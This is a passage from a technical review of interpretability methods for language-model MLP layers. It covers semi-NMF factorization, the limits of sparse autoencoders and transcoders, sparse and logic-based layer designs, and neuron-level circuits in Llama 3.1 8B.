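The clearest finding is that the parts for the seven days of the week share a core group of neurons, while each day also has neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Monday's own neurons raised the score of "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the other six. A person reading the factorization can therefore see how the model builds a specific concept on top of a general one. In a PFC block, parts with so much in common would compete strongly, and inference would need many steps to separate them.

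### What a description leaves out

Like any post hoc factorization, semi-NMF leaves the model computing with its original activations $v$. The MLP's output, with output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, is

$$W_{\text{out}}\,v = W_{\text{out}} W h + W_{\text{out}}(v - Wh)$$

The parts account for only the first term, and the second can matter even when the reconstruction error is small. Suppose two neurons have activations $(10, 0.5)$ and the only part is $(1,0)$. The squared error is about 0.25% of the total squared activation, but an output that reads only the second neuron, with a weight of 4, falls from 2 to 0 when computed from the reconstruction.

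Steering also leaves this question open, because it shows only that the model reacts when someone adds a direction to its activations, which can happen even if the model never uses that direction on its own.

Testing whether a method recovers the right parts requires a model whose parts are known. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model in which every MLP output is a sum of at most eight vectors, with non-negative weights, from a fixed set of 8,192. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these outputs with the correct number of features and the correct number of active features, so it could have represented the true decomposition perfectly.

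The autoencoder's reconstruction error was 3.8%, but the cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest learned one averaged only 0.465. With 8,192 random directions in a space of this size, it would be about 0.24. A transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input rather than from the output itself, had an error of 1% and a similarity of 0.709. As with the two-pixel images, a good reconstruction did not determine the parts. Korznikov and colleagues did not test semi-NMF, which solves for its codes and might do better or worse.

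The description may also change when the meaning does not. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) looked for rewordings that would change the 20 most active features of sparse autoencoders and transcoders. For a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym could leave only about 11 of the 20 in place, averaged over layers, and rephrasing the whole sentence could leave about five. An autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B was steadier, with about 17 left after a synonym replacement and about 14 after a rephrasing.

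Some of these changes may reflect real changes in GPT-2's computation, because the model predicted a different next token after 21% of the synonym swaps. Ladner and Althoff therefore also computed guaranteed limits on how far a stand-in can differ from the computation it represents. Training the GPT-2 autoencoder to account for these limits reduced the limit for one layer by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to remain after a rewording.

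A PFC block in a language model would have no such gap, but its code could still change when someone rephrases a sentence.

### Readable layers without NMF

*Mixture of Decoders*, the design of Oldfield and colleagues, comes closest to the size of models in everyday use. An MLP computes a hidden vector $z$ and multiplies it by one output matrix. A Mixture of Decoders layer has thousands of output matrices, called experts, and uses a few of them for each token:

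$$y = \sum_n a_n W_n^T z, \qquad a = \mathrm{TopK}(G^T x)$$

The matrix $G$ scores the experts, and TopK keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the others to zero. Storing every expert in full would be impractical. For GPT-2, 21,490 matrices of 3,072 by 768 would contain 51 billion weights. Oldfield and colleagues instead derive all experts from one shared matrix $D$, and each expert only rescales the outputs of $D$ by its own vector $c_n$. The layer then simplifies to

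$$y = (C^T a) \odot (D^T z)$$

where the rows of $C$ are the vectors $c_n$. This takes 37.7 million weights, eight times as many as the MLP it replaces.

Oldfield and colleagues trained each new layer to imitate an MLP in an already trained language model, then measured how well the model predicted text with the new layer in place. They used four models with 124 million to three billion parameters. At every value of $K$, the loss was lower than with transcoders of the same size, and it stayed close to the original model's even when few experts were active. They trained 108 sparse layers, including the rival designs, which is too few to replace every MLP in all four models. The results therefore don't show how errors would build up if every MLP were replaced.

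One test of readability was whether the activity of a single expert could identify, for example, the category of a news article. The best experts did about as well as the best transcoder units, and steering with experts gave similar results. These tests show more about when an expert is active than about what it does. An expert rescales $D^T z$, where $z$ is as dense as in any MLP, so it doesn't add a fixed vector, and the same expert can push an output up for one token and down for another.

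The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues is simpler and was readable enough to serve as the test case above. Its MLP is an ordinary one with a limit on the number of active neurons:

$$y = V_{\text{out}}\, \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{relu}(V_{\text{in}}\, x)\big)$$

The model has five layers with 8,192 neurons each, and eight of those neurons can be active per token. Korznikov and colleagues trained it from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by a language model. Its loss was 1.466, about the same as that of a dense model with an eighth as many neurons. Finding the top eight still requires a score for every neuron, so each sparse MLP needs about four times as many multiplications as the dense one.

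Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits, and the loss roughly followed

$$\text{loss} \approx 1.70\; M^{-0.038}\, K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons divided by the width of the residual stream. Lowering $K$ from 64 to 8 therefore takes only about 2.3 times as many neurons to make up for. They see this as a route to larger readable models, but the formula comes from five-layer models that only had to learn children's stories.

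The readability test had GPT-4o-mini describe a neuron from the passages that activated it most, then use the description to predict which other passages would activate it. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, and 66.7% for a dense model with the same number of neurons, where guessing would give 50%. The sparse model's predictions were also easy to trace. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to keep 95% of the probability of "eat". For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough, and the median was 12.

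Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, builds the hidden units from logical operations. The layer computes two sets of values between 0 and 1,

$$A = \sigma(W_a x), \qquad B = \sigma(W_b x)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Half of the hidden units are products $A \odot B$, which one can read as "A and B", and the other half are $A \odot (1-B)$, or "A and not B". In one demonstration, Oskin set up a unit whose $A$ detected "king" and whose $B$ detected "France". The unit became active only in texts that contained both.

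Such units are readable only if their values are mostly near 0 or 1. Oskin encouraged this with a penalty on $v(1-v)$ for each value $v$, and the penalty backfired. If a value has mean $\mu$ over the training text, then

$$\text{average of } v(1-v) = \mu(1-\mu) - \text{variance of } v$$

This is zero for a detector that switches between 0 and 1, but also for one stuck at 0 or 1. Most detectors got stuck, and only 2% still responded to the text. The model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 153 to 240. Oskin then added a penalty for values that hardly vary, which lowered perplexity to 144 and raised the share of working detectors to 25%. Letting each unit learn how far to blend its logical operation with an ordinary GELU unit raised the share to 78%.

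The resulting model has 125 million parameters and 12 layers. Oskin reports that it matches a conventional model of the same size on perplexity and LAMBADA and does slightly better on grammar. Each result comes from one training run. Training became unstable when more than about half of the units in a layer were purely logical.

A detector counts toward the 78% if more than half of its values are within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and the variance of its values is at least 0.003. This test doesn't measure whether a person would understand the detector, and a switch that is on for four tokens in a thousand passes it. When Oskin checked whether a detector's unit promotes a recognizable category of words, 38.7% did, or 65.3% with the help of a learned translation for each layer.

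Many units also duplicate one another. Removing any single "A and B" unit had almost no effect, while removing all of them raised the loss by 0.65. Oskin estimates that the first layer contains about 180 copies of each distinct operation. A further penalty on units that are active together made the circuits easier to trace. With this penalty, about 15 components accounted for the prediction of "than" after "The cat is much bigger", compared with about 1,200 in a conventional model. Other predictions still depended on hundreds of components.

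The readability figures for the three designs measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the designs. What each layer shares with a PFC block is easier to compare.

| | PFC block with NMF | Mixture of Decoders | Sparse Transformer | Legible Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active terms per token | No limit | $K$ experts | At most 8 neurons | Penalty favours few |
| Each unit adds a fixed vector | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
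| Non-negative amounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly always |
| Non-negative weights | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reconstructs its input | Yes | No | No | No |
| Computation | Repeated steps | One pass | One pass | One pass |

All three alternatives are designed to make the output a sum of few terms, which the PFC block does not guarantee. Unlike the PFC block, they allow negative weights, so two active units can push an output in opposite directions. They also do not reconstruct the input, so they lack the comparison between input and reconstruction that could help detect unfamiliar data.

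TopK makes units compete, but it doesn't account for what they have in common. Take the earlier parts $a = (1,1,0)$ and $b = (0,1,1)$ as neurons. On the image $(1,1,0)$, $a$ scores 2 and $b$ scores 1, so a limit of one active neuron correctly removes $b$. But that limit also removes one of the two parts from $(1,2,1)$, which contains both. A limit of two keeps both parts for that image but leaves $b$ active for $(1,1,0)$. Iterative inference gets both images right because it subtracts only what another part already accounts for.

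### Ordinary neurons as a basis

All of this work assumes that the neurons of an ordinary MLP are a poor basis for explaining a language model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on Llama 3.1 8B by looking for circuits, which are small sets of units that are enough to produce a behaviour. It used a grammar task in which the model should, for example, prefer "like" to "likes" after "The athlete that the managers".

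For each candidate circuit, they set all units outside it to their average activation and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb remained. They also did the reverse, setting the units inside the circuit to their averages, which should remove the preference. Circuits of about 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two word positions as two units, passed both tests almost perfectly. The model has about 459,000 neurons. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

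Earlier studies reached a different conclusion partly because they examined the entries of the MLP's output vector, which have no special status, since one can rotate the residual stream. The hidden neurons form a natural set of axes because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. Using them instead of the output entries made circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with a better way of estimating each neuron's effect, which needs only one backward pass.

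Circuits of neurons also leave nothing out of the MLPs they describe, whereas a sparse autoencoder always has an error term that its features do not explain. But a circuit with few neurons can still be hard to interpret. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse layers, a typical dense neuron drew on about 150 neurons from the sparse layer. One dense neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time.

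Arora and colleagues did find neurons with recognizable roles in a harder task, in which the model has to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing their activations changed the answer. Anyone who proposes a factorized layer for language models would therefore have to show that its parts are easier to use than the MLP neurons it replaces, since those neurons require no new architecture or extra training.
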